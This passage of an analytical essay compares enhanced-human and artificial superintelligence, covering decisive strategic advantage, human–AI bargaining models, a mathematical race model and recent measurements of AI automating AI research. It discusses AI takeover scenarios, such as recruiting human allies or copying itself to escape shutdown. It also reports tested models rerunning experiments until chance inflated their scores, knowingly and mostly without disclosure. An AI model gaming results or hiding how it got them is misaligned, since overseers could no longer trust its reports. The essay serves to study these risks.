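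Pearce describes the same inheritance in harsher terms. He thinks humans have a heritable tendency to harm members of other races and species, and to compete with anyone who is not their identical twin, when circumstances trigger it. Men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and governments spend over a trillion dollars a year on weapons. Pearce adds that genes are not destiny and that everyday violence has declined, but he considers preserving human nature a greater threat to the future than runaway AI. He concludes that people should rewrite themselves, while Vinge, starting from much the same premise, suspects that a new kind of mind might be safer.

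Pearce's remedy may come too late. He considers lifelong drugs that reproduce the warmth of MDMA without its toxicity, higher levels of the bonding hormone oxytocin, and an engineered form of mirror-touch synaesthesia. He acknowledges that oxytocin can make people more hostile to outsiders as well as fonder of their own group, and that people who did not become more trusting could easily exploit those who did. He expects messy political compromises to last for centuries and inherited genetic change to take at least as long. Buyers of enhancements are likely to want intelligence before kindness, because intelligence benefits the person who has it, while much of the benefit of kindness goes to other people.

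Vinge's alternative also has weaknesses. Evolution gave humans parental love and sympathy as well as rivalry, and a mind built from nothing would lack all three unless its designers put them in. Such a mind could be dangerous without being aggressive, like the paperclip machine. Developers today also don't start from nothing, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many examples of people's worst traits.

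The futurist Michael Anissimov took Vinge's worry further in a 2013 interview with George Dvorsky, which Gizmodo (2016) reprinted. He thought a radically amplified human would be less predictable and controllable than a machine could be. He argued that the brain is so finely tuned that most disturbances to it cause some kind of insanity, though the patient may feel perfectly sane. Even a sane person who was cleverer than everyone else might feel so alienated that they suffered an "empathy break" and became a psychopath. Others might keep a "merely human-level morality" and use a vast intellect for pleasure or even genocide. Anissimov also coined the name "Maximillian" for a leader who uses enhancement to make his own position unassailable.

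Anissimov supports the claim about alienation with little more than Hemingway's remark that intelligent men need drink to put up with fools. The claim about morality is harder to dismiss, because cleverness has never reliably made people good. But he compares a flawed human with an ideal machine. He says engineers could give an AI benevolent and stable motives from the start, and that it would keep them "if it's programmed properly". Nobody knows how to program an AI that way, so his comparison does not show that the machine is the safer choice.

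The danger from an enhanced elite would depend largely on how long its advantage lasted. If other people could buy the same implant or treatment a few years later, the elite would resemble the first owners of computers, and Vinge's point about losers copying winners would apply. But the first enhanced people might use their intelligence to enhance themselves again before anyone caught up, or to stop others from trying. If each enhancement made the next one easier, as a biointelligence explosion would require, the first people to start could easily stay ahead.

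### People who stay as they are

The philosopher Nicholas Agar considers the position of the unenhanced in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within the abilities of the best-functioning natural humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which he thinks could take people so far beyond those abilities that they become a different species. Bronstein's sympathetic *Book review* (2010) in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* sets out Agar's main reasons.

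One concern is safety. Agar thinks posthumans might exceed humans in ability as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, in which case the two groups could not deal with each other as moral equals. Posthumans might then treat humans merely as means. For example, people who had made themselves extremely long-lived would lose many more years if a medical treatment went wrong, so they would have a motive to try it on ordinary people first. James Hughes, a sociologist who favours enhancement, predicts that humans, chimpanzees and posthumans will enjoy common rights as persons. Agar replies that chimpanzees have no such political protection now, and that even animal-rights activists put humans first when they cannot save everyone.

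The analogy with chimpanzees is imperfect in an important way because unenhanced people, unlike chimpanzees, could bargain, go to court and explain why an experiment on them is wrong. Posthumans would have no trouble understanding them. But slave owners also understood the people they owned, so this difference is only partly reassuring.

Agar's other main objection would apply even if posthumans were kind. He thinks that humans have good reason, from their own point of view, to value human art, relationships and morality, and he sees no evidence that posthumans would share these values. Bostrom expects posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics, but Bronstein sides with Agar, remarking that few humans take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, as our nearest relatives do. A defender of enhancement could answer that human cultures have often changed in ways that would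 have dismayed their founders, and that later generations were glad of it. This answer would satisfy the posthumans, but it gives present-day people, whose standpoint Agar is defending, no reason to want the change.

He places the burden of proof on the enhancers, who must show that good outcomes are very probable, not just possible. Leaving human nature alone would not meet this demanding standard either, if Pearce is right about aggression and modern weapons. Bronstein adds that many people would never get to choose. The world's poor cannot always get malaria treatment, and are unlikely to be among the first to get longer lives or better brains.

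Agar's reasoning about chimpanzees resembles Eden's about pigs and anthills, which Eden intends to cover any superintelligence, whether "artificial, posthuman, alien, or whatnot". If the danger comes from the gap in intelligence, it makes little difference to the less intelligent people whether the superintelligence descended from humans.

Eden's argument from indifference weakens his description of the posthuman scenario as "usually utopian". He supports the label by listing what our descendants would gain, but that argument concerns people who do not become posthuman. The scenario could therefore be a utopia for posthumans and a disaster for everyone else. Eden gives no reason to think that descent from humans would prevent indifference, and he needs one to treat the posthuman scenario as the opposite of the dangerous one.

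He could have argued that the first enhanced people would have unenhanced parents and friends, and would have grown up under laws and customs that protect ordinary people. Pigs never had such ties to humans or such protections. But these ties would weaken over later generations, while the gap in intelligence grew.

### What competition might remove

Even if the first posthumans were kind and shared their technology with everyone, competition among their successors could produce a bad future. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues against assuming that evolution will keep producing things we value just because it has produced minds, love and art so far.

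Bostrom describes a society of uploads, who can reproduce by copying themselves, so the most productive kinds soon dominate. They find it efficient to hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised software, until nothing in the system is conscious. The economy might be far more complex than ours, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. He also describes a future in which minds remain conscious but give up humour, play, art and conversation. Our ancestors may have developed a taste for these partly because they were a hard-to-fake way to show off health and intelligence. Once there were easier ways to check the quality of a mind, those who did nothing but work could outcompete everyone else.

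Bostrom does not claim that either future is likely. Both require fierce competition and minds that can easily alter or copy themselves. Under those conditions, the founders' good intentions offer little protection, because the minds that leave the most copies will come to dominate.

This is awkward for Pearce, because he relies on selection himself when he asks whether superintelligences might stimulate their own pleasure centres and lose interest in everything else. He answers that such minds would lose out to others that kept expanding. The same process could eliminate his happy posthumans if minds that felt anxious, or felt nothing, worked slightly harder. He argues plausibly that a permanently happy mind could function well, but to survive unrestrained competition it would have to function at least as well as every rival.

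Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single highest authority such as a world government or a superintelligent machine. It would change the terms of competition so that living a valuable life did not put a mind at a disadvantage. To succeed, it would need enormous power to stop anyone from breaking away, and it would have to judge correctly which lives are valuable. If it judged wrongly, its power would trap everyone in a false utopia.

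### Descendants we might not recognise

All these arguments assume that we could tell a good posthuman life from a bad one. The philosopher David Roden questions this in *The Disconnection Thesis*, his chapter of the 2012 volume. In his account, humans belong to a vast network of people, institutions, languages and tools that depend on one another. A descendant of ours becomes posthuman when technical change enables it to live and pursue its own ends outside that network, whatever its abilities and whether or not it has lost some human essence. Roden uses "descendant" broadly, so both an enhanced person and a machine could become posthuman by gaining this independence.

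Descent in this sense describes only where a mind came from, and it puts few limits on what the mind is like or wants. Although Roden does not say that posthumans must be incomprehensible to us, he thinks we would have to make some, or become some, to find out what they are like. We may therefore be unable to judge whether creating posthumans is a good idea until it is too late to decide against it.

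Pearce reaches a similar conclusion through a fable about a tribe of people blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that causes visual experiences and tries to tell the others how important they are. He is right, but he has no words that could convince them, and he sounds mad. Pearce thinks we are in the tribe's position for most possible kinds of consciousness. In thousands of years, our re-engineered descendants might share none of our basic concepts, and perhaps only some version of our mathematical physics would survive.

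This does not trouble Pearce, because he believes control over the brain's reward system could guarantee that the new experiences were wonderful. If only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, that would be enough to make the future good, however strange. Someone who also values friendship or the survival of particular human cultures would need to know much more about these descendants before wishing for them.

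Vinge saw that the same estrangement could occur within a single life. A mind that stayed at the same capacity could not live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. It would have to keep growing, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, for the person it used to be. He gave no answer, although his hope that humans would become their own successors depends on one. Successors who felt nothing for their earlier selves could remember where they came from and still not want to protect the people who had stayed behind.

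## Do the two versions exclude each other?

Vinge hoped that people would become their own successors. Whether that would rule out machines as successors too depends on which question one asks. Could both kinds of superintelligence exist in the same world? Could a single future be good for some people and bad for others? Would the kind that arrives first keep the other from arriving? People often confuse these questions, but they have different answers.

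Artificial and posthuman superintelligence could exist together, since building a superintelligent machine does not make it physically impossible to enhance a brain. A single future could also be good for some people and bad for others, for example if posthumans prospered and neglected everyone else. It is much harder to say whether the first kind to arrive would prevent the other, because that depends on its power and goals.

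### Eden's race

Eden writes that the two scenarios do not exclude each other but are in a race, whose outcome may make the difference between the best and the worst developments in human history. He sums up the question as "AI or IA?", a phrase he credits to George Dvorsky. He also puts it in Pearce's terms, asking whether our successors will be our descendants.

If both kinds of superintelligence can exist, losing the race might mean only arriving second, which need not be a disaster. The outcome matters as much as Eden thinks only if the loser never arrives, or arrives in a world where it has no influence. A machine victory would also have to be terrible and a posthuman victory wonderful, and neither is safe to assume.

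Similarly, Pearce's question has more than two possible answers. Our successors could include both our descendants and machines. David Roden uses "descendant" broadly enough that such machines would count as descendants.

Eden's comparison works only if the two kinds of superintelligence share a finish line, they are distinct enough for one to win, and the winner can exclude the loser.

### What winning would mean

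Reaching superintelligence first wins the race only if it also brings enough power. Bostrom calls that power a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz, quotes the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already described how whoever held such a lead could stop others from catching up and so become a singleton, the single highest authority in the world. Either kind of mind could win in this sense, since his examples include both a friendly superintelligent machine and a "transcending upload", an uploaded person whom engineers have enhanced to superintelligence.

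The same power would let a superintelligent machine forbid brain enhancement, or let enhanced people forbid AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a state with superintelligent AI could use threats or military force to stop every other AI programme, which would make its dominance permanent.

If the first superintelligence, whether artificial or posthuman, had no decisive advantage, it would have to live with others that were still developing, and the second kind could follow. *The Polarity Problem* calls a future shaped by one superintelligence unipolar and one shaped by several multipolar. A multipolar future could contain both machines and posthumans, though it might not be peaceful.

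A system that greatly exceeded people only at hacking and weapons design might gain a decisive advantage without being superintelligent, while a true superintelligence with close rivals might have no decisive advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage is relative to the situation, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Enhancement could therefore affect the race even if enhanced people never won it. If it made people better at defending their institutions, a machine would need a larger lead to dominate them.

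Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that being much more powerful than an opponent is enough to impose one's will without causing unacceptable moral harm. The United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have only stone-age technology, yet they have violently repelled most attempts at contact. These cases are much less reassuring about a machine that did not care how many people it killed, since an industrial state could easily take North Sentinel if it were willing to kill the islanders.

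Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed how Cortés and Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Some objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also commented, arguing that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. The leading AI companies now spend far more than that, so they would need a smaller jump. But Christiano's main point still holds that a fast and surprising jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, while slower progress probably would not, because others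 would have time to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt.

The two kinds of winner might also use the same advantage differently. The United States alone had nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the restraints on humans in such a position would not apply to an artificial system. For example, few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might. Enhanced people might keep some of this caution, unless they edited it out.

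Both could also lose. The EA Forum entry notes that domination may be harder to achieve than destruction. An AI system that released a lethal virus and then stopped working for lack of maintenance would end human enhancement, along with everything else humans do, without winning anything itself. Mateusz quotes the term "suicide race" for a contest in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. The term comes from the argument over an AI race between the United States and China, but it fits this possibility too.

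### Telling the rivals apart

AI and IA are linked. Vinge remarked that advances in AI would often have uses in IA, and the reverse. Merge Labs, which is developing brain–computer interfaces, is a current example. In *Investing in Merge Labs*, OpenAI writes that AI will speed up the company's research and interpret users' intentions from weak and noisy brain signals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) repeats a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also co-founded Merge Labs.

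Shared technology does not end a race, any more than two armies stop being enemies because they buy from the same arms maker. It would end only if people and machines became hard to separate. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, distinguishes three ways the relationship could develop:

- **Fusion.** People join their minds to AI through implants or upload themselves, as Kurzweil expects, until the distinction between biological and nonbiological minds effectively disappears.
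- **Replacement.** Software improves itself so quickly that biological humans become irrelevant, as Good and Yudkowsky foresee. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis imagines a more violent version, a "gigadeath" war between humans and machines.
- **Co-evolution.** People stay biological and use ever better AI to rewrite their genes and brains. Their improved minds then devise better tools for the next round of editing.

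Only replacement is a race with a loser. Fusion leaves no separate contestants, and in co-evolution the machines are people's equipment.

Pearce expects co-evolution. He thinks digital computers will never have unified conscious minds, so people could not survive uploading and software could not achieve what he counts as full superintelligence. This view rests on his conjecture, which he admits is speculative, that the brain uses quantum effects to bind separate sensations into one experience. Even if he is right about consciousness, unconscious software could still displace people by doing their work better or by defeating them in a conflict. Pearce replies that people could switch off the computer at the mains, unless the software could watch and control everyone. But switching off one computer would not stop software that had copied itself to others. His argument gives some reason to doubt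 fusion by uploading, but very little reason to doubt replacement.

In his earlier paper, Pearce warns that the contrast between biological and artificial superintelligence may be "another false dichotomy". Enhanced bodies would contain more and more synthetic parts, including AI on chips, and he expects symbiosis and then metamorphosis rather than simple replacement. He still distinguishes the two, but by whether a mind feels anything rather than by what it is made of, and he expects our successors to keep an organic, conscious core.

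Other writers would blur even that boundary. According to the extended mind thesis, tools outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind. *AI as IA* (2025) suggests that the line between enhancing a person and giving them a useful tool may depend on whether one accepts that thesis. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions that future AI might help to dissolve the neatly defined individual. Vinge wondered what would happen when people could copy and merge pieces of a self, and suggested that whether two minds counted as one might depend on how fast the connection between them was.

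If that happened, it would be pointless to ask whether the human or the machine had won. But the joint system could still have unequal parts, which we could check by asking what would happen if one were missing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) discusses a biological case. Mitochondria, which supply energy to most complex cells, descend from independent organisms. Most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over them. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. A merger between people and machines could also begin as a partnership, but it might only postpone the replacement of humans if the human part survived only as long as the rest of the system needed it.

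### If aligned AI arrives first

An aligned artificial superintelligence could help people become superintelligent too, and might well be the quickest way to do it. Building the artificial version first would then lead to the posthuman version, and Eden's choice between AI and IA would disappear. This could be very good both for people who want enhancement and those who do not, since an aligned AI could protect people who stayed as they were.

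However, the AI would have to be aligned with more than its owners. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises the possibility that a single person might use millions of superintelligent systems to seize power, and that person could then keep enhancement for a few favourites. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) predicts that if one AI overtakes all its rivals, the future will have value provided that AI is aligned with humanity's collective interest or with a reasonably selfless human.

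The AI might also limit how far people could enhance themselves. Bostrom stresses that a singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, and that a machine might govern so lightly that people hardly noticed it. But a singleton by definition can prevent threats to its own supremacy. If the AI meant to remain one, it could let posthumans become more intelligent only as long as it could still contain them. This limit might not bother people who mainly want to be healthier and cleverer, but those who want humans to become their own successors would get much less than they hoped for, unless the AI eventually gave up its position.

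### If misaligned AI arrives first

A misaligned AI with a decisive advantage would probably be a disaster for enhanced and unenhanced people alike, and could prevent any further enhancement. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that the AI researcher Richard Sutton suggests AI agents might eventually succeed us, and thinks humans should not resist their rise. Even on that view, replacement would benefit the successors rather than the people they replaced.

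An AI without a decisive advantage might leave room for people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. People can move to a rival AI's territory or threaten to produce no more than they need to live, so the AI does better by taking only part of what they make. The worst outcome requires three conditions at once, including that humans have nowhere else to go. People who kept some of their output could in principle go on developing enhancements. An AI that took part of their output might even want enhancements that made them more productive, but it would have a strong reason to prevent any that made them better at resisting.

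All this supposes that people make something the AI wants. Mohseni's model of bargaining between humans and AI shows what happens as that stops being true. Let *x* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and let *γ* be the fraction it would lose in a conflict with humans. If the AI does not care about people at all, they can end up better off than before only if

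*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

Suppose people need 10 per cent of resources, the AI could produce 95 per cent of its output alone, and it would lose 2 per cent in a conflict. Keeping people's contribution and avoiding a conflict is then worth 7 per cent to the AI, less than the 10 per cent people need, so no bargain it would accept leaves them as well off as before. People can be useful and still fall short, because their contribution and the damage they could do must together be worth more to the AI than the resources they need. American horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but most of the horse population disappeared.

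Mohseni assumes that AI will become less dependent on people and less vulnerable to them as it grows more capable. Mohseni also accepts that an AI might leave people no worse off if it could get all it wanted without touching anything they have. That requires a goal that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. Enhancement could help by making people more useful or more dangerous to the AI, but only if it gave them abilities the AI could neither supply for itself nor easily counter.

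### If enhanced people arrive first

Enhanced people would have a better chance than we do of building an aligned AI, because they would understand minds better, but they could also build a dangerous one sooner. Pearce argues that people who edit their own brains would keep getting better at it. His argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis applies just as well to people who build machines, so the arrival of posthumans might bring artificial superintelligence closer.

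This order of events would be good for almost everyone if the enhanced people used their new abilities to work on alignment before capability and treated unenhanced people well. But rival groups of enhanced people would face the same pressure to hurry that companies and governments face now. Their intelligence might help them see the danger and agree to slow down, but they would still have an incentive to break the agreement.

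They might instead decide never to build a superintelligent machine. If they had a decisive advantage, they could enforce that decision on everyone, which is the clearest way the posthuman version could exclude the artificial one. Ordinary people would then be safe from machines but wholly dependent on posthumans. Bostrom explains that a bad singleton is worse than a bad government because there are no other countries outside it. When a single country is badly run, some of its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and their success may inspire reform.

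### If both rise together

Machines and people could also improve side by side, with neither far enough ahead to dominate. This is closest to Pearce's co-evolution. It sounds like the safest arrangement because each side could check the other, though it would last only while the two stayed closely matched.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models humans and AI systems as populations that affect each other's growth. Copies of an AI system share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them at once. If people prefer to restore the systems that have helped them, a family of AI systems that gives up some growth to help people will recover better from such failures. Selection can then favour helpful systems even though none of them intends to be kind.

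The mechanism requires people to judge accurately which systems have helped, and AI to still need people for repairs. Both conditions can fail. Judging AI systems takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, each person does better by leaving the judging to others. AI systems may also learn to repair themselves. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, Lo and Zhao find that it may not be enough for humans to survive.

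Once AI can grow without people, small differences can compound. A larger human population can restore more systems, which makes helpfulness more valuable to AI and in turn supports more people. A shrinking population reverses the process. AI's dependence on people gives some protection against this, because in the model, AI that cannot restore itself declines along with the people it harms and so never eliminates them. Lo and Zhao do not model enhancement, but it could slow the decline by making people better at telling helpful systems from those that only seem helpful.

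People would not all benefit equally even while the balance lasted. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one computed example, a small group controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not care about anyone. Well before that point, everyone else is better off only if the AI is highly aligned. The first enhanced people could be such a small group if they had skills that machines lacked, and they would then do well for a time while others lost.

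It would help to agree on how to share power before anyone knew who would have it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China, which might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. Once one country had superintelligence, that country would no longer have a reason to share. People who expect to be enhanced and people who do not could make a similar bargain now, while few can be sure which group they will be in. A bargain with an AI is harder to make. Mohseni recommends securing commitments from AI while people can still halt its development, but concedes that these commitments would have to bind a system that might later outthink whoever enforced them.

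## What would decide a race between augmented humans and machines?

People and machines would stay evenly matched only as long as both improved at similar rates. At present machines improve much faster, largely because a more capable version takes less time to design, build and test. Even a large human lead would not last, because a rival that keeps doubling its abilities soon makes up any fixed lead. People could keep pace only if AI made human enhancement enormously faster, or if progress in AI slowed.

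### Brains and machines compared

Nerve impulses travel at about 100 metres a second, as Pearce notes. Signals in an optical fibre travel about two million times as fast. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. But the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons work in parallel, so these ratios are a poor measure of how much faster a machine can think.

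Comparing finished output is fairer. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI planned to offer one of its models at 750 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 560 words a second, more than 200 times as fast as people talk. Vinge imagined a mind that ran a million times as fast as ours, which could fit a year of thinking into about half a minute. But speed helps only with work that doesn't have to wait for something else. A machine must wait as long as a person would for a cell culture to grow or a training run to finish.

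Machines can be made much larger than human brains. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, while a machine can fill a warehouse and its owners can build another. But the brain uses far less power, about 20 watts, while a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, can draw 700. A child also learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that an AI model needs. These advantages matter less if companies are willing to pay for the electricity and can find enough data.

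Copying probably makes a bigger difference than speed or size. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a researcher, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once a company has trained an AI system that can do research, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At busy times, two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working at once. A thousand copies are less useful than a thousand different experts, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes, but they are available immediately.

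Machines are also easier to edit. Developers can retrain a model, test it on thousands of problems, and return to the old version if the new one is worse. They understand too little of a model's inner workings to make very precise changes, but they can try many changes and discard the failures. A person who makes a harmful change to their own genes may be unable to reverse it.

All of this shortens the machines' improvement cycle. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Parents who chose better genes for a child would wait two decades or more before that child could help design the next enhancement. Implants would avoid that wait but would still need years of trials. A person can start using a new AI tool in an afternoon, so the human cycle is slower for methods that change the brain itself.

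### Horses and motor cars

In 1993, Vinge reasonably expected IA to be easier than AI because evolution had already done the hardest work in humans. But developers have since built capable systems without first understanding the brain, by training large networks on human writing and other data. A working brain is also not necessarily easy to improve, since nothing in its evolution favoured parts that an engineer could later replace.

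Vinge offered a possible precedent for building a new kind of mind on top of an old one. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on growing crystals. But in his theory, biological life eventually took over and no longer needed the crystals, so the precedent is not encouraging for the humans in a human–machine partnership.

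Yudkowsky and Soares deny that enhanced humans could keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford launched the Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car, but argue that nobody would have built one before the racing car, or at about the same time, even by starting up to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

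The analogy between horses and cars shows how a good starting point can become a constraint. A horse in 1908 had balance, eyesight and four working legs, which no car had. Engineers surpassed the horse with wheels and petrol engines, which they could enlarge, test and replace far more easily than muscle. Anyone improving a horse has to make every change compatible with the rest of the animal.

However, the analogy does little to support the claim that AI is easier to improve than brains, though it illustrates it, because we know only with hindsight that engines were easier to improve than horses. Horses also had no influence over how much money went into cars, whereas people can decide how much to spend on AI and on enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by saying only that enhancement could not keep up with "unrestrained AI progress". They favour enhancing people, because smarter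 people might find a way out of the danger.

### A simple model of the race

Vinge's argument is about the head start that humans have, while the horse analogy is about rates of improvement. The rates usually matter more, as a calculation with hypothetical numbers shows. Let "ability" mean the amount of useful research a group can do in a year.

Suppose people start with a hundred times the ability of machines, machine ability doubles every year, and human ability doubles every 25 years. Machines gain one doubling a year and people gain 0.04, so the gap closes by 0.96 doublings a year. A hundredfold lead is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 doublings, so machines would catch up in about seven years. A thousandfold lead would last only three and a half years longer. Even if human ability doubled every five years, machines would close the hundredfold gap in just over eight years.

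This treats the two sides as separate, but machines could also help people enhance themselves. A second version of the model includes that help:

*h*′(*t*) = *a*·*h*(*t*) + *k*·*m*(*t* − *d*)

Here *t* is time in years, and machine ability *m* grows at a steady rate *b*. The other symbols each stand for something people disagree about.

| Symbol | Meaning | The dispute behind it |
|---|---|---|
| *h* and *m* | Human and machine ability; *h*′ is the yearly increase in *h* | Whether one scale can measure both kinds of mind |
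| *a* | Growth rate of human ability without help from machines | How well genetic changes, implants and other enhancements work |
| *b* | Growth rate of machine ability | Whether AI progress will speed up, continue or slow down |
| *k* | How much each unit of machine ability adds to human ability per year | Whether AI's discoveries would work in people, and whether AI or its owners would share them |
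| *d* | Delay before a machine's work improves adults who can use it | How far anyone can shorten trials, regulation and childhood |

If *b* is larger than *a*, help from machines eventually accounts for most of the human improvement, and human ability grows at the machines' rate. Its yearly increase is then *b*·*h*. Machine ability *d* years ago was *m*·e^(−*b*·*d*), where e is about 2.718, so the equation becomes *b*·*h* = *a*·*h* + *k*·*m*·e^(−*b*·*d*). Rearranging it gives the ratio of human to machine ability in the long run:

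*h*/*m* → *k*·e^(−*b*·*d*) / (*b* − *a*)

With help from machines, this ratio settles at a fixed value instead of falling towards zero. Machines might be a thousand times as able as people, for example, but they would not go on to become a million times as able.

Most of the gap between people and machines comes from the delay, whose effect depends on how many times machines double while people wait. With yearly doubling, *b* is about 0.69, and with human doubling every 25 years, *a* is about 0.03. If *k* is 0.1 and there is no delay, people end up with about 15 per cent of the machines' ability. A ten-year delay for trials and growing up gives machines ten more doublings, which cuts the ratio by a factor of 1,024 and leaves people with about one part in 6,800. To make up for this, *k* would have to be a thousand times larger. If machines doubled only every five years, the same delay would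 cut the ratio by just a factor of four.

The model assumes that human ability will double every year forever once machines are helping, which is too favourable to people because a brain inside a skull would surely reach some limit. It also leaves out the possibility that research meant to help people could increase *b*. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before biologists could finish the work.

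Machine growth might not be steady either. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes a "speed explosion" in which AI designers double the speed of computers after every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Within four years, their speed would grow without bound unless physics limited it. Under those conditions, any delay would leave people too far behind to catch up, however much the machines helped them. If machine progress stopped instead, people could eventually catch up.

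### How fast machines now improve AI research

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement, which bears directly on *b*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

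Infobae reports that part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated. People still supplied most of the important ideas. Staff who worked on the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. Others said that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to check closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster.

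*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. It set eight machine-learning problems, and the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts also took part, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the baseline. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

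This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The slower figure is close to the yearly doubling in the illustration, but it covers only eight problems and does not measure general ability. The difference between the two figures shows how much any estimate of *b* depends on what one measures.

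The problems were also easier than real research in one important way, because the models could see how well they were doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few for statistical confidence. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this does not show that people were more inventive on these problems.

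David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

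Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. Newer models that had apparently memorised the human method still could not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been "exceptionally fast".

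These findings are compatible. Machines have become very good at improving a result they can measure, but are still poor at inventing a method from scratch and judging honestly whether it works. Owen and Bye tested only one invention, so their result could change quickly. Machines also do not have to improve themselves unaided to advance in the race. Human researchers can keep supplying inventions while agents do more and more of the remaining work, and *b* includes both contributions.

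### Would progress slow down?

Past growth is a poor guide to future growth if it is about to end. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the example of a well-known 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Thorstad thinks believers in an intelligence explosion make a similar mistake on a larger scale. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

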